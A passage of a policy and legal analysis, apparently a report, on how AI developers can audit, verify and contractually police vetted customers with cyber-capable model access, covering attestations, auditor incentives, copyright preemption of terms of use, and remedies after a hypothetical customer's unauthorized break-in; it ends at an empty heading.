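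OpenAI's cyber addendum, Anthropic's commercial and service-specific terms and Google's addendum give the developer no right to audit a customer, whether by entering its premises, examining its systems or sending in an auditor. A privately negotiated contract or Anthropic's portal terms might include such a right. Audit clauses are common in business software contracts. Oracle's standard license agreement, for example, has long let Oracle audit a customer's use of its programs on 45 days' written notice. In Europe, the customer may have a right to audit the developer, because Article 28 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires a company that processes personal data on a customer's behalf to allow audits by that customer. A European bank may therefore be able to audit an AI developer even if the developer can't audit the bank.

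An audit of a testing firm can be simple. The auditor could pick 20 sessions from the logs and ask for the signed letter authorizing each one. The sample should come from the logs because the firm's own list of jobs won't include unauthorized work, such as a tester's break-in at a former employer.

### Can developers trust attestations?

Without inspections, the developer has to rely on customers' signed statements, and it can't act on a false one until it discovers the truth. Facebook's experience with Cambridge Analytica, a British political consultancy, shows that this can take a long time.

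Aleksandr Kogan, a researcher at Cambridge University, built a personality-quiz app that about 300,000 Facebook users installed. The app also collected data about their friends, and Facebook later estimated that up to 87 million people were affected. Kogan broke Facebook's rules by passing data to Cambridge Analytica. When the *Guardian* reported this in December 2015, Facebook banned the app and demanded that Kogan and the company certify that they had deleted the data. Both provided the certifications. In March 2018, journalists reported that Cambridge Analytica might still have the data, and Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, acknowledged in a post that month that Facebook had learned this from the press. Facebook did not send forensic auditors until then, more than two years after the first report. Cambridge Analytica denied keeping the data, and Facebook could not tell whether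 this was true because it had not checked when it received the certifications.

A promise to delete exploits would have the same weakness, because the developer can't see a copy on another drive. But the case is about one company with a strong motive to keep valuable data, so it can't show how often ordinary customers sign false statements.

For a time, signing a form before filling it in seemed to make such statements more honest. *Signing at the beginning makes ethics salient* (Shu, Mazar, Gino, Ariely and Bazerman, 2012) reported this effect from two laboratory experiments and a field study of 13,488 car insurance customers. Customers who signed first reported driving about 10% more miles, which the researchers took as a sign of honesty because higher mileage can raise the premium.

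In 2020 the same five researchers, with Ariella Kristal and Ashley Whillans, reported that they could not replicate the result. Their paper, *Signing at the beginning versus at the end does not decrease dishonesty*, found no effect in five variations on the original experiments, with 4,559 participants in total, or in a direct repeat of one original experiment, with 1,235. In 2021 the research blog Data Colada showed that someone had fabricated the insurance data. Real drivers' mileages cluster around typical distances, but the mileages in the data were spread almost evenly between zero and 50,000, with none higher. The journal retracted the 2012 paper that September.

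So OpenAI and Anthropic shouldn't expect more honest answers from moving the signature box on an application form. But these experiments compared signing first with signing last, so they don't show whether signing makes people more truthful than not signing. An attestation may still prompt a manager to find out whether background checks exist, which is perhaps its main practical benefit.

### Can developers trust audits?

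Audits are only better than attestations if the auditor has a reason to report bad news. The best evidence comes from Gujarat, a state in western India that required polluting factories to hire private auditors to measure their emissions. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan, 2013) reports a test of a different system.

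The researchers studied 473 factories over two years and randomly assigned 233 of them to the new system. In those factories, they assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and sent other technicians to repeat some of the measurements. In the second year, they also paid auditors more for accurate readings.

Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulate matter, but the researchers took their own measurements and found that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings were just below the limit. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report a factory as compliant when it wasn't. The factories also cut their pollution, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, presumably because they expected the regulator to see truthful reports. Because the researchers introduced most of the changes together, the experiment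 doesn't show how much of the improvement came from random assignment and how much from the pay or the repeat measurements.

In security audits, the company being assessed usually chooses and pays the assessor, as in the old Gujarat model. For example, an in-house red team applying to Anthropic can prove that its organization has a security program by submitting a current ISO/IEC 27001 certificate or a SOC 2 Type II report, two common forms of outside security assessment. Professional reputations and licensing rules may keep these assessors more honest than Gujarat's auditors were, but they have the same incentive to please the client.

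Anthropic does try to avoid relying on the applicant's word. It prefers links to sources it can check independently, such as public registries, and warns that a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough. This works for an accreditation, but there is no public registry of background checks. Instead, Anthropic could choose a few approved firms at random each quarter, name two of each firm's users, and ask for dated proof that the firm checked them. This would be a cheap way to copy the repeat measurements in Gujarat without visiting the customer.

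### Confidentiality and client privilege

Customers have good reasons to resist both logging and audits. A penetration tester's prompts may describe unpatched flaws in a hospital's network, which the tester has probably promised to keep secret. The law limits who may see certain records at banks and drug companies. If a law firm shares privileged material with an outsider, US courts may decide it has given up the privilege, and an opponent could then demand the material in a lawsuit. A developer that stores the findings of hundreds of testing firms also becomes an attractive target for thieves.

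Anthropic's commercial terms treat customer content as the customer's confidential information. Anthropic may share it only with employees, agents and advisors who need to know and who have similar confidentiality duties. It could therefore show a suspicious log to an outside forensic firm, but it generally couldn't give the log to the payroll victim unless the law or a court required it.

Many customers still found 30-day retention hard to accept. Axios reported that Anthropic had predicted the policy would be unpopular and would pose "real risks to our business success", especially if competitors didn't follow. On August 19, OpenAI offered an alternative, described in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026). Anthropic announced its own version on September 1 and promised eligible customers zero data retention on Fable 5 and 5.1 until that version was ready. Competition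 may not have been the only reason for the change, since Anthropic had consulted more than 100 customers, but a strict retention rule is evidently hard for a developer to maintain alone.

In both designs, prompts and responses can stay in storage that the customer controls, while automated systems look for patterns across many requests. Under OpenAI's Private Safety Processing, the customer receives the full alert. OpenAI learns only the alert's category and severity unless the customer chooses to share more, and it may use that information to decide whether to act against the account. Anthropic's alerts contain no prompts or responses. They go to the customer, whose staff investigate, according to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. The announcement doesn't mention Anthropic's staff receiving a copy. However, Anthropic runs the detection for customers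 who use its platform, and its systems presumably record what they flag.

Having the customer keep the logs and receive the alerts works well for a large bank with one dishonest employee. The bank's security team wants to catch that person and is better placed to do so than someone at Anthropic, because it knows which tests the bank approved. In a six-person testing firm, the person who receives the alerts may be the tester with the grudge. And if the firm itself is dishonest, the developer has to ask the firm for evidence that the developer once held itself.

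OpenAI can withdraw zero data retention from a specific customer where that is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent "severe risk activity", and its staff may then read content that the classifiers flag. But OpenAI has to notify the customer in writing first, so a guilty customer will know to stop. It would help if the agreement also required customers to preserve their logs once an alert arrives and treated deleting them as a breach.

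Independent auditors could handle what remains. An auditor under a duty of confidentiality could read both the flagged conversation and the client's authorization letter, then tell the developer only whether they match, so the developer wouldn't need to see the hospital's flaws. Given the evidence from Gujarat, the developer or an industry fund should choose and pay the auditor, though the customer may dislike this. Legally privileged files would need more care, and the customer's lawyers might have to hire the auditor themselves.

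Technology might reduce the number of people needed to check for breaches. In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, OpenAI engineer Sai Deep Tetali argued that encryption and confidential computing, which processes data inside protected hardware, can give stronger guarantees about access than a written policy. Tetali also listed appeals and incidents among the unsolved problems. Appeals still require people, because someone has to read the letter when a firm says it had permission for a test.

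Auditing every approved customer this way would be expensive, particularly for individuals and small firms doing defensive work. Anthropic could start with Specialized Access, the tier with the smallest teams and the closest review.

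## Would a court uphold the terms?

Suppose Anthropic concludes from a flagged conversation or an auditor's report that the payroll firm broke its promises, and brings a claim. Before disputing the facts, the firm's lawyers would look for reasons the promises don't bind it. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2025), by Peter Henderson and Mark Lemley, covers many of those reasons, but it mainly addresses terms that anyone can accept by using a website or downloading a model. Several of its objections are weaker when the customer is an approved business, but a few are just as strong.

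### Henderson and Lemley's argument

Software companies often enforce restrictions through copyright. Copying a program without permission is infringement, so the owner can attach conditions to its permission and sue anyone who copies while breaking them. Henderson and Lemley argued that AI companies mostly can't do this, because they probably own no copyright in what they supply.

US copyright law requires a human author, as a federal appeals court confirmed in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* in March 2025. The Copyright Office's 2023 guidance compares a prompt to instructions for a commissioned artist, because the user describes the result but the machine works out the details. If anyone owns the copyright in the exploit that the tester requested, it is more likely to be the tester than Anthropic, and AI companies generally assign their rights in outputs to users anyway.

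The same problem affects model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. No person chooses the individual numbers, and copyright doesn't protect a method of operation. Copyright does protect compiled software, which is also a string of numbers, but Henderson and Lemley argue that weights are different because nobody wrote them, whereas a compiler translates code a programmer wrote. The software that runs a model is probably copyrightable, but users of a downloaded model can switch to other software.

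Without copyright, the company has to rely on its contract. But copyright law may preempt a contract claim that recreates a right the law withholds.

Other laws offer little protection where the terms fall short. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act restricts bypassing technical locks on copyrighted works, but the Copyright Office says that getting around a model's guardrails doesn't count as bypassing such a lock. In California, trespass to a company's servers requires harm to the servers. Trade secret law permits reverse engineering, and the main federal computer-misuse statute rarely covers a mere breach of website terms.

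Henderson and Lemley expected courts to be hardest on bans on competition, such as a rule against training a rival model on the outputs, because such a ban controls what people do with uncopyrightable text and may also violate antitrust law. Terms on responsible use have a better chance. For example, a court could see a ban on creating malicious code as protecting public safety rather than controlling copying.

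Henderson and Lemley considered a hypothetical disinformation campaign that pastes ChatGPT's replies into social media. If OpenAI sued the organizers, its claim would involve the copying of text it doesn't own, which favors preemption by copyright law. But OpenAI could answer that it objects to the purpose of the copying and the damage to its business. Henderson and Lemley thought a court might side with OpenAI on policy grounds. They were more doubtful about an old Midjourney term that threatened users who infringed other people's intellectual property, because that term was really about copying.

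They concluded that highly specific terms that are "furthest from copying" may survive, especially if the user actually agreed to them. They would still prefer that legislatures, rather than private contracts, restrict harmful uses.

### When copyright law displaces a contract

Preemption comes in two forms. *Express preemption*, under section 301(a) of the Copyright Act, displaces state-law rights equivalent to those of a copyright owner, such as the rights to copy and distribute a work. To decide whether a claim is equivalent, most courts ask whether it requires an "extra element" that makes it different in kind from a copyright claim. Courts have preempted claims even over uncopyrightable material, such as facts and ideas in written works, because otherwise a contract could restrict what Congress left free. *Conflict preemption*, which is broader and less predictable, displaces state law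 that obstructs the purposes of the Act, even if the rights aren't equivalent.

The leading case for enforcing contracts is *ProCD v. Zeidenberg*, which the federal appeals court for the Seventh Circuit decided in 1996. ProCD sold a database of telephone listings on disc, with a license that banned commercial use. Matthew Zeidenberg bought a copy and resold the listings online. The court assumed that copyright didn't protect the listings but enforced the license anyway, because a contract binds only its parties while a copyright binds everyone. On that reasoning, agreement itself is nearly always an extra element.

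The Second Circuit, which covers New York, reached the opposite conclusion in *ML Genius v. Google* in 2022. Genius, a website where fans transcribe song lyrics, accused Google of displaying transcriptions copied from its site in breach of the site's terms. Genius didn't own the lyrics, and Google said it had paid the owners. The court held that the Copyright Act preempted the contract claim because Genius was trying to control copying.

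Genius asked the Supreme Court to step in, arguing that at least five circuits disagreed with the ruling and only one agreed. The US Solicitor General criticized the idea that copyright law "categorically" bars claims over a promise not to copy, according to Complete Music Update. But she called the case a "poor vehicle" for clarifying the law, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Tells Supreme Court to Turn Down Google Lyric Scraping Case* (2023), and the Court declined it that June. The count of circuits is itself debatable, since litigants and courts cite the same cases for opposite conclusions, according to Dinsmore's *With End-User License Agreements, Which Will Prevail*. *ProCD* itself did not exempt everything with the label "contract" from preemption.

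OpenAI and Anthropic are both based in San Francisco, so the Ninth Circuit matters most to them. There, in May 2024, the US District Court for the Northern District of California, in *X Corp. v. Bright Data Ltd* (2024), used conflict preemption instead. Bright Data had been collecting public posts from X, formerly Twitter, and selling the data, which X's terms forbade. Judge William Alsup found that X's claims about copying and selling conflicted with the Copyright Act in three ways:

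- X held only a non-exclusive license to its users' posts, yet it wanted an owner's power to keep others from copying them.
- Its terms would have removed everyone's right to make fair use of the posts.
- They would also have locked up material that Congress left unprotected, such as user names and likes.

The law firm Skadden, in *District Court Adopts Broad View* (2024), called the decision arguably a significant departure from years of rulings about extra elements. The legal scholar Guy Rub welcomed it in *X Corp. v. Bright Data is the Decision We've Been Waiting For*, a guest post on Eric Goldman's blog. He noted that conflict preemption let the judge avoid many Ninth Circuit cases that had rejected express preemption of contract claims.

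The most relevant recent ruling went against an AI developer. Reddit sued Anthropic in a California state court in June 2025 for allegedly scraping its users' posts to train Claude. Anthropic moved the case to federal court, arguing that Reddit's claims were really copyright claims. On March 30, 2026, Judge Trina Thompson, who sits in the same district as Alsup, disagreed and sent the case back to state court. She found an extra element in every claim, including breach of contract, according to Crowell & Moring's *Northern District of California Court Holds State Tort and Contract Claims Not Preempted* (2026).

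In a similar earlier case, the Software Freedom Conservancy, a nonprofit, sued the television maker Vizio for source code promised under an open-source license. Vizio also tried to use preemption to keep the case in federal court and failed (Meeker, 2024, *Data Scraping Opinion Implications for AI and Open Source Copyright Issues*).

Neither ruling overturns Alsup's, because district judges don't bind each other. Both rulings also addressed the narrower question of whether the case belonged in federal court. A defendant generally can't move a case there based only on a conflict preemption defense, so Anthropic could probably still raise that defense in state court.

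Anthropic's defeat helps it against its own customers. Had Anthropic won, the payroll firm could have cited the ruling to argue that contract claims about online services are really copyright claims. Henderson and Lemley had predicted this dilemma. AI companies that scrape the web benefit from broad preemption when they are defendants, so they may be reluctant to sue over their own terms.

### How far the argument reaches approved customers

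A court would first decide whether a contract exists. US courts generally enforce "clickwrap", where the user has to click to agree, and refuse to enforce "browsewrap", where the terms are only posted somewhere on the site. Sign-in pages stating that anyone who continues accepts the terms fall between the two. In *Chabolla v. ClassPass* (2025), the Ninth Circuit found that one such page did not bind a customer of a fitness service.

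An approved business has named a signer, proved its identity and accepted terms that it can download, which is far more than clicking past a notice. In the X case, Alsup held that even browsewrap bound Bright Data, because it was a sophisticated company that knew the terms. The payroll firm would have almost no chance of persuading a court that it never made an agreement. It could only dispute whether the agreement includes certain documents, such as a help page that it never accepted.

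The argument that there is nothing to license is also much weaker here. A contract needs an exchange, but the exchange doesn't have to involve intellectual property. A university that rents out time on an electron microscope has no copyright in the customer's images, but it can still enforce a rule about which samples go into the machine. Likewise, the firm gets continuing use of a model on computers that Anthropic controls. Henderson and Lemley accepted that a company can generally refuse access altogether, but not that this justifies every condition it might attach, so preemption still matters.

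Whether preemption applies depends on the promise. The table gives a rough forecast for each one, based on how closely it resembles a ban on copying.

| Promise | Resemblance to a ban on copying | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Not to break into systems without authorization | Very little; it concerns harm to other people's systems | Should survive |
| To give true answers and attestations | None | Should survive |
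| Not to share credentials or sell access | Little; it concerns who may use the service | Should survive |
| To keep exploits secret and delete them | Considerable; it limits copying and distribution of outputs | Probably survives, but with more risk in the Second Circuit |
| Not to train rival models on outputs | Very close | Most likely to fail |

The duty in the fourth row, to encrypt and delete exploits, would fill the gap that the file-transfer theft exposed, but it would also restrict what customers do with text that may have no owner. A customer in New York could cite *Genius* and argue that the developer is claiming a copyright owner's control over distribution. The developer would reply that it wants secrecy for safety and is not trying to sell the text. That reply should usually work, because even Alsup said that copyright law should not preempt a platform's claims to protect its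 users' privacy. The agreement should therefore state the safety purpose and limit the duty to working exploits and unpatched flaws, because a general ban on sharing outputs would be much easier to attack.

A customer's promise to pay gives Anthropic only limited help against preemption. Courts that otherwise preempt contract claims often allow claims based on a promise to pay, and approved businesses usually pay for access. But Anthropic would be suing over a break-in, and the firm may have paid every bill. In the X case, the company's wish for payment even counted against it, because it suggested that X was willing to let people copy the data as long as they paid.

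Conflict preemption is harder to rule out, but Alsup left room for agreements like these. He distinguished X's "massive regime of adhesive terms", which affected hundreds of millions of people, from "an arm's length contract between two sophisticated parties". A vetted program falls between the two. Its customers are mostly businesses and far fewer than X's users, but they accept a standard form and probably can't negotiate much of it. Individuals in Defense Access or Daybreak Blue would fit the second description least well. Alsup's distinction was also an aside, so another judge could ignore it.

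Alsup's second ruling in *X Corp. v. Bright Data Ltd* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, November 2024) is more useful to developers. It let X pursue its claims about improper access but still rejected those about copying. X now alleged that Bright Data used fake accounts and millions of rotating network addresses to get around X's limits. A customer that lends its login to an unapproved company could face a similar claim, because the developer would be complaining about the use of its service, not about copies of the output.

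The same order shows how a developer could lose a good case by presenting it badly. X argued that it took care not to sell data to bad people, whereas Bright Data would apparently sell to anyone. Alsup replied that X should then have brought claims based on those interests, which it had not done. If Anthropic sued the payroll firm for an unauthorized attack, its complaint should be about the attack. If it also demanded royalties on the exploit, the firm could argue that Anthropic was seeking a kind of copyright.

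A claim for breach of contract in California requires damage caused by the breach, and Alsup dismissed X's access claims in May because X had not detailed any. The claims survived in November after X alleged server failures and more than $100 million a year in extra capacity. A single break-in at another company would not burden Anthropic's servers like that, so Anthropic would have to allege some other damage, perhaps the cost of its investigation.

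An arbitrator may decide these questions instead of a judge. In *The Terms and Conditions of Generative AI*, Newman and Sawicki (2026) found arbitration clauses in 51% of the terms they surveyed, which covered 86 widely available AI tools. US courts can overturn an arbitrator's award only on narrow grounds, which generally don't include an ordinary legal mistake about preemption. The side that loses on preemption in arbitration will therefore probably not get to argue it again in court.

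### Did the signer have authority?

A company may try to get out of the agreement by arguing that the employee who accepted it had no authority to do so. OpenAI's addendum makes the signer attest to having authority, but under US agency law, an employee can't create authority just by claiming it. The company must have given the employee actual authority or acted in a way that led the developer to reasonably believe it had, such as by giving the employee a senior title and letting them handle contracts.

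Suppose a junior analyst at a bank accepts the terms without asking anyone. If the bank finds out the next day and closes the account, it has a fair argument that it never agreed. That argument is very unlikely to succeed if the bank's security team knowingly uses the model under those terms for six months, because a company that keeps the benefits of a contract normally ratifies it. The defense is therefore strongest when the customer has barely used the model and has had little chance to do harm. Developers can weaken it further by emailing the terms to the customer's legal department.

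### Are the terms too vague?

A court can refuse to enforce a promise if it can't tell what would count as a breach. Henderson and Lemley expected vague restrictions on AI use to face closer scrutiny than specific ones. However, judges dislike voiding a business contract that both sides have been performing, so they usually try to interpret it first. They look at the whole document and at trade practice, and if real doubt remains, they may choose the interpretation less favorable to the company that drafted the contract.

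This would help customers in borderline cases. A court would probably read OpenAI's exclusion of uses that "may cause harm" narrowly enough to allow ordinary testing. The hospital's testers could also benefit from the mismatch between OpenAI's two definitions of cyber abuse. The payroll tester would not benefit, because breaking into a former employer's system without permission is abuse on any reading.

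Terms can also be too specific. A list of forbidden techniques will miss new ones, and a customer could argue that anything not listed is allowed. A general ban with worked examples would be safer. One example could be a tester who finds a password to a system that the client's letter doesn't cover.

### Does "sole discretion" mean anything goes?

Most US states imply a duty of good faith into every contract. A suspended customer would argue that Anthropic breached this duty, even though Anthropic reserves "sole discretion" to withdraw access. Courts differ on how much the duty limits a power the contract expressly grants.

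California courts tend to respect clear wording. In *Third Story Music v. Waits* (1995), Warner held the rights to early recordings by the singer Tom Waits, and its contract let it choose whether to market them. Warner turned down a licensing deal because Waits objected, and Third Story Music, which was due royalties, sued. The court sided with Warner because the contract plainly gave it that choice and Third Story had received guaranteed payments. By the same logic, a firm that received the access it paid for would struggle to show that Anthropic had to keep supplying it.

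New York's highest court was more demanding in *Dalton v. Educational Testing Service* (1995). The testing company had reserved the right to cancel scores it thought invalid. When Brian Dalton's combined SAT score rose by 410 points, the company suspected that someone else had taken the test and refused to release the result. Dalton sent in evidence, including statements from people who had seen him in the room, and the company failed to consider it properly. The court held that this breached the duty of good faith, but it ordered the company only to consider the evidence, not to release the score.

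A penetration-testing firm whose account is suspended after an automated flag is in a similar position. If the firm sends its client's authorization letter and nobody at the developer reads it, the firm would have a claim under the *Dalton* reasoning. If it won, the developer might have to read the letter but not restore access. A developer can mostly avoid this problem by having a person review each appeal and record the reason for the decision. It would have more trouble defending a suspension imposed for an unrelated reason, such as to punish a customer for buying from a rival.

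### Can the developer change the terms by posting them?

The overwhelming majority of the terms that Newman and Sawicki surveyed let the provider change them at any time. OpenAI, for example, can change its biology terms just by posting an update. A court might not enforce a change that the customer never heard about. In *Douglas v. Talk America* (2007), a telephone company posted a new contract on its website, adding charges and an arbitration clause. The Ninth Circuit held that the new terms didn't bind a customer who had no notice of them, because customers have no duty to keep checking a website for changes.

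A laboratory that signed OpenAI's biology terms in August could cite *Douglas* to challenge a stricter rule that OpenAI posted in October without telling anyone. OpenAI could point out that the lab agreed in advance to updates by posting, but emailing the lab would avoid the dispute. Anthropic's method for its verification programs is safer, at least for the initial terms, because customers must accept those before they get access.

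The timing of a change also affects whether a court will enforce it. Developers can fairly easily attach new conditions to future access, such as Anthropic's requirement of phishing-resistant authentication from December 15, because a customer that objects can stop using the model. A new duty to delete exploits that a customer has already made is harder to impose, particularly if the customer has left. Courts are least likely to enforce changes made during a lawsuit. After suing Bright Data, X added a ban on helping others violate its terms, then tried to sue over that too. The US District Court for the Northern District of California refused to consider the new ban, noting that X had cited no case in which a court let one party rewrite a contract during litigation about it.

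### Could a term be against public policy?

Courts can refuse to enforce a promise that harms the public, even between willing businesses. But the public interest favors letting the developer enforce most terms on hazardous capabilities. A ban on breaking into other people's systems, for example, supports the criminal law. Henderson and Lemley also thought enforcing some narrow terms on responsible use would be desirable.

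Several companies' general terms protect the developer's own position by banning customers from using a model to build competing products. This is a problem for security companies that develop AI tools themselves. California voids most agreements not to compete, and other states limit how long they last and where they apply. A security company that trained its own flaw-finding model on Claude's outputs would therefore have a respectable defense, though Anthropic could probably still cut off its access.

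Terms that discourage safety research can also be challenged. Henderson and Lemley criticized the terms of Meta's Llama 3.2 for banning the removal of safety measures without exempting good-faith researchers. In a vetted program, the worst such term would be a confidentiality clause that stopped a customer from reporting a crime to the police or a dangerous flaw to the people it endangers. A court would probably refuse to enforce that clause, but it would normally leave the rest of the agreement in place, so the payroll firm would still be bound by the ban on unauthorized break-ins.

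## What can a developer or a victim obtain after misuse?

If an arbitrator agrees that the ban on break-ins binds the payroll firm, Anthropic's remedies depend on other clauses and on how much money the firm has. A developer would normally start with suspension and termination, which don't require a judge, before seeking money or a court order.

### Suspension and termination

Under the late November 2026 version of its commercial terms, Anthropic may suspend a customer if it "reasonably believes" that the customer is violating the Usage Policy or the service-specific terms. It can do this within minutes, doesn't have to prove the violation or warn the customer first, and owes nothing for the work the customer loses. A flagged conversation plus a complaint from the former employer would probably be enough to support that belief.

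Clause 5 of OpenAI's cyber addendum gives OpenAI even more freedom, letting it suspend or terminate cyber access without a refund whenever it thinks this necessary. Under the May 2025 version of its ordinary services agreement, OpenAI can also take the milder step of asking the customer to suspend a single user, and can suspend that user itself if the customer is slow to act. At the payroll firm, that would remove the tester and let everyone else keep working. This is a sensible first step if the firm is cooperating, but a poor one if the owner planned the attack.

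Ending the contract takes longer. To terminate for material breach, Anthropic must send a notice detailing the breach and wait 30 days, and the customer keeps its contract if it cures the breach in that time. It isn't obvious whether a break-in can be cured. Anthropic would say it can't, because the intrusion has already happened, but the firm would say it cured the breach as far as anyone could by firing the tester and compensating the victim. Anthropic can avoid this argument because it may also end any contract on 30 days' notice without giving a reason, which takes no longer and gives the customer no chance to cure. It can suspend the customer's access during those 30 days.

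OpenAI's agreement has the same 30-day cure period but no general right to terminate without a reason. The addendum labels a false application answer a material breach, so OpenAI needn't argue about how serious it was. But it doesn't remove the cure period, and a customer might try to cure a false answer by correcting it. OpenAI would probably cut off the cyber access immediately under clause 5 and argue about the rest later.

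When an OpenAI contract is terminated, the customer must also immediately pay any unpaid minimum commitment, unless it ended the contract for cause. A firm that committed to $2 million a year for three years and lost its contract after the first year would owe $4 million. OpenAI could claim this as a debt without showing that the attack caused it any loss, though the firm might argue that the charge is an unenforceable penalty.

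Neither step removes exploits that the customer has already saved. Anthropic's terms let each party ask the other to destroy its confidential information, but a customer's outputs are the customer's information, so Anthropic can't use this right to get an exploit deleted. A guilty firm could ask Anthropic to delete the conversation in which the tester requested the exploit. For Mythos, Anthropic could keep the conversation under its separate right to retain data. For other models, it could probably keep it under an exception for material retained to comply with the law, because a company that expects a lawsuit generally has to preserve evidence.

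### Damages

To win damages in California, the developer has to prove a contract, its own performance, a breach and a resulting loss. It must first try to settle the dispute informally, for 45 days under Anthropic's terms or 60 under OpenAI's. Arbitration then commonly takes many months.

The hard part of a developer's contract claim is showing a loss it can recover. Contract damages compensate the party that brings the claim, and the payroll break-in mainly hurt the former employer. Anthropic's own losses might be staff time, forensic experts and perhaps customers who left after reading about the attack. Lost customers are very hard to trace to one incident, and Anthropic's terms exclude consequential and indirect damages anyway, including lost revenue and goodwill. The terms cap other damages at the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months. The firm might argue that the forensic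 bill is also a consequential loss. A developer could prevent that argument by listing investigation costs as direct damages in its terms.

OpenAI's ordinary agreement has a similar cap, with exceptions for indemnities, unpaid fees, gross negligence and willful misconduct. ConductAtlas' *Exceptions to aggregate liability cap* (2026) quotes the same exceptions from the version dated January 1, 2026. The cyber addendum removes every limit on the customer's liability under the addendum. OpenAI can therefore claim all of its own losses, but it still has to prove them.

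Liquidated damages would ease the problem of proof, though neither company's published terms include them. California law is fairly favorable to such clauses in business contracts. Under section 1671(b) of the Civil Code, the clause is valid unless the party resisting it shows that it was unreasonable under the circumstances when the parties made the contract. The customer therefore has the burden of proof, and the loss the parties could have expected matters more than the actual loss.

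The California Supreme Court explained the limit in *Ridgley v. Topa Thrift & Loan* (1998). A lender charged borrowers six months' interest for repaying early if they had ever been late with a payment. The court treated this as a penalty for lateness because the charge bore no reasonable relationship to the harm a late payment could cause the lender.

The relevant harm in a vetted program is presumably the developer's, so a clause demanding $40 million for any breach would very likely fail. A schedule of smaller amounts would be easier to enforce, perhaps $25,000 for reporting suspected misuse late and $400,000 for an unauthorized attack, if records of past investigations supported those figures. The amounts should vary with the breach, since charging the same for a minor breach as for a serious one looks like punishment. Anthropic would also need to exempt these payments from its liability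 cap, or a firm that pays $50,000 a year could never owe more than that. The test is stricter for individuals who buy access for personal use. In their contracts, a clause setting damages in advance is void unless the actual damage would be extremely difficult to determine.

### The indemnity

If outsiders harmed by misuse bring a claim against the developer, the developer can use the indemnity to make the customer pay. Anthropic's customers must defend Anthropic against claims related to use that violates the Usage Policy or the service-specific terms, and must pay any judgment. Under clause 6 of OpenAI's addendum, the customer must cover what OpenAI has to pay third parties because someone used approved credentials in violation of the addendum. Neither indemnity has a cap. The developer must connect the outsider's claim to a prohibited use but doesn't need to prove which employee was responsible.

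The indemnity is worth nothing to the developer if the victims sue only the firm. If they sue the developer, it may have to wait years for their case to end before collecting from the firm.

OpenAI's indemnity clause is stronger than Anthropic's. Anthropic's customer doesn't have to pay to the extent that the allegation arises from Anthropic's own fraud, willful misconduct, violation of law or breach of contract. Anyone who sues Anthropic will allege that it did something wrong, so the customer's lawyers would look for an allegation that fits one of these exceptions. OpenAI's clause doesn't list any such exceptions, but California courts often refuse to apply a general indemnity to the protected party's own active negligence unless the wording clearly covers it.

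Both companies' main agreements also let the customer control the defense. If victims sued Anthropic for $40 million, a six-person testing firm could choose Anthropic's lawyers and set their strategy. Anthropic would surely rather run its own case, even if it risked losing an indemnity that the firm can't afford to pay.

### Who bears a $40 million loss?

Suppose a customer pays $2 million a year, has $5 million in assets, and commits misuse that costs outsiders $40 million. For simplicity, assume that it has no insurance, that its creditors can reach all its assets, and that there are no legal fees.

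If the outsiders have no valid claim against the developer, they can collect $5 million from the customer and bear the other $35 million themselves. If they win the full $40 million from the developer, the customer owes the developer all of it under either company's terms but pays only $5 million, so the developer bears the other $35 million.

| | Anthropic's Commercial Terms | OpenAI's cyber addendum |
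|---|---|---|
| Limit on claims for the developer's own losses | $2 million, with no consequential loss | None |
| Limit on the indemnity | None | None |
| Most the customer can pay | $5 million | $5 million |
| Outcome if outsiders can recover only from the customer | Outsiders lose $35 million | Outsiders lose $35 million |
| Outcome if outsiders recover in full from the developer | Anthropic loses $35 million | OpenAI loses $35 million |

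The two contracts give different results only for the developer's own losses. Suppose the developer also spends $6 million investigating the misuse and helping software vendors issue patches, and that all of this counts as direct loss. The customer goes bankrupt, and its remaining $5 million is split between the developer and the outsiders in proportion to what each is owed. The outsiders have no claim against the developer. OpenAI's claim is uncapped, so it would claim the full $6 million and receive about $650,000. Anthropic's claim would be capped at $2 million, and it would receive about $240,000. The difference of roughly $410,000 would come entirely from the outsiders' share.

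A richer customer, such as a bank with $500 million available, could pay everyone, and the uncapped indemnity would then fully protect the developer. A $10 million insurance policy would cut the $35 million shortfall to $25 million. But California law doesn't allow an insurer to cover a policyholder's own willful act, so an insurer is more likely to pay after an employee's private attack than after one the company planned.

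These results come from the published terms. The program terms that Anthropic shows applicants could set a different cap or remove it. Contracts for particular buyers can also differ a lot. OpenAI's agreement for US government buyers, approved in April 2026, contains no customer indemnity and doesn't list breach of the agreement as a ground for suspension.

### Injunctions

A developer needs an injunction to make a customer delete an exploit from its shared drive, because an award of damages would not require deletion. OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms both let the developer seek an injunction in court without arbitrating first. OpenAI's exception to arbitration covers orders to stop "unauthorized use or abuse of the Services" or infringement of intellectual property. A former customer that keeps an old exploit could argue that this exception doesn't apply because it no longer uses the services.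 Anthropic's exception avoids this problem because it covers any equitable relief.

For a preliminary injunction, which applies while the case continues, a federal court uses the test from *Winter v. NRDC* (2008). The developer must show that:

- it is likely to win the case;
- it is likely to suffer irreparable harm without the order;
- the balance of hardships favors it;
- the order is in the public interest.

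A permanent injunction requires much the same under *eBay v. MercExchange* (2006), except that the developer must have won its case and shown that money would not be an adequate remedy. For a preliminary injunction, California's state courts mainly weigh the chance of success against the harm each side would suffer before the case is decided.

The developer must show irreparable harm to itself, which is a problem when the exploit threatens a hospital and not Anthropic. Anthropic could cite damage to its reputation and the lawsuits it might face, while the danger to the hospital would count toward the public interest. A judge would probably grant the order if the exploit works and the customer has no good reason to keep it. Developers could also ask customers to agree in advance that misuse causes irreparable harm, although courts don't have to accept that. OpenAI's agreement has a similar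 clause, but it covers only breaches of confidentiality, and the exploit is the customer's confidential information, not OpenAI's.

In an emergency, a judge can issue a temporary restraining order within a day or two, sometimes without hearing the other side. A customer that disobeys the order risks punishment for contempt of court. The order also binds the customer's staff and anyone who knowingly helps them disobey it, but it does not bind a thief who had already copied the exploit.

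### False attestations

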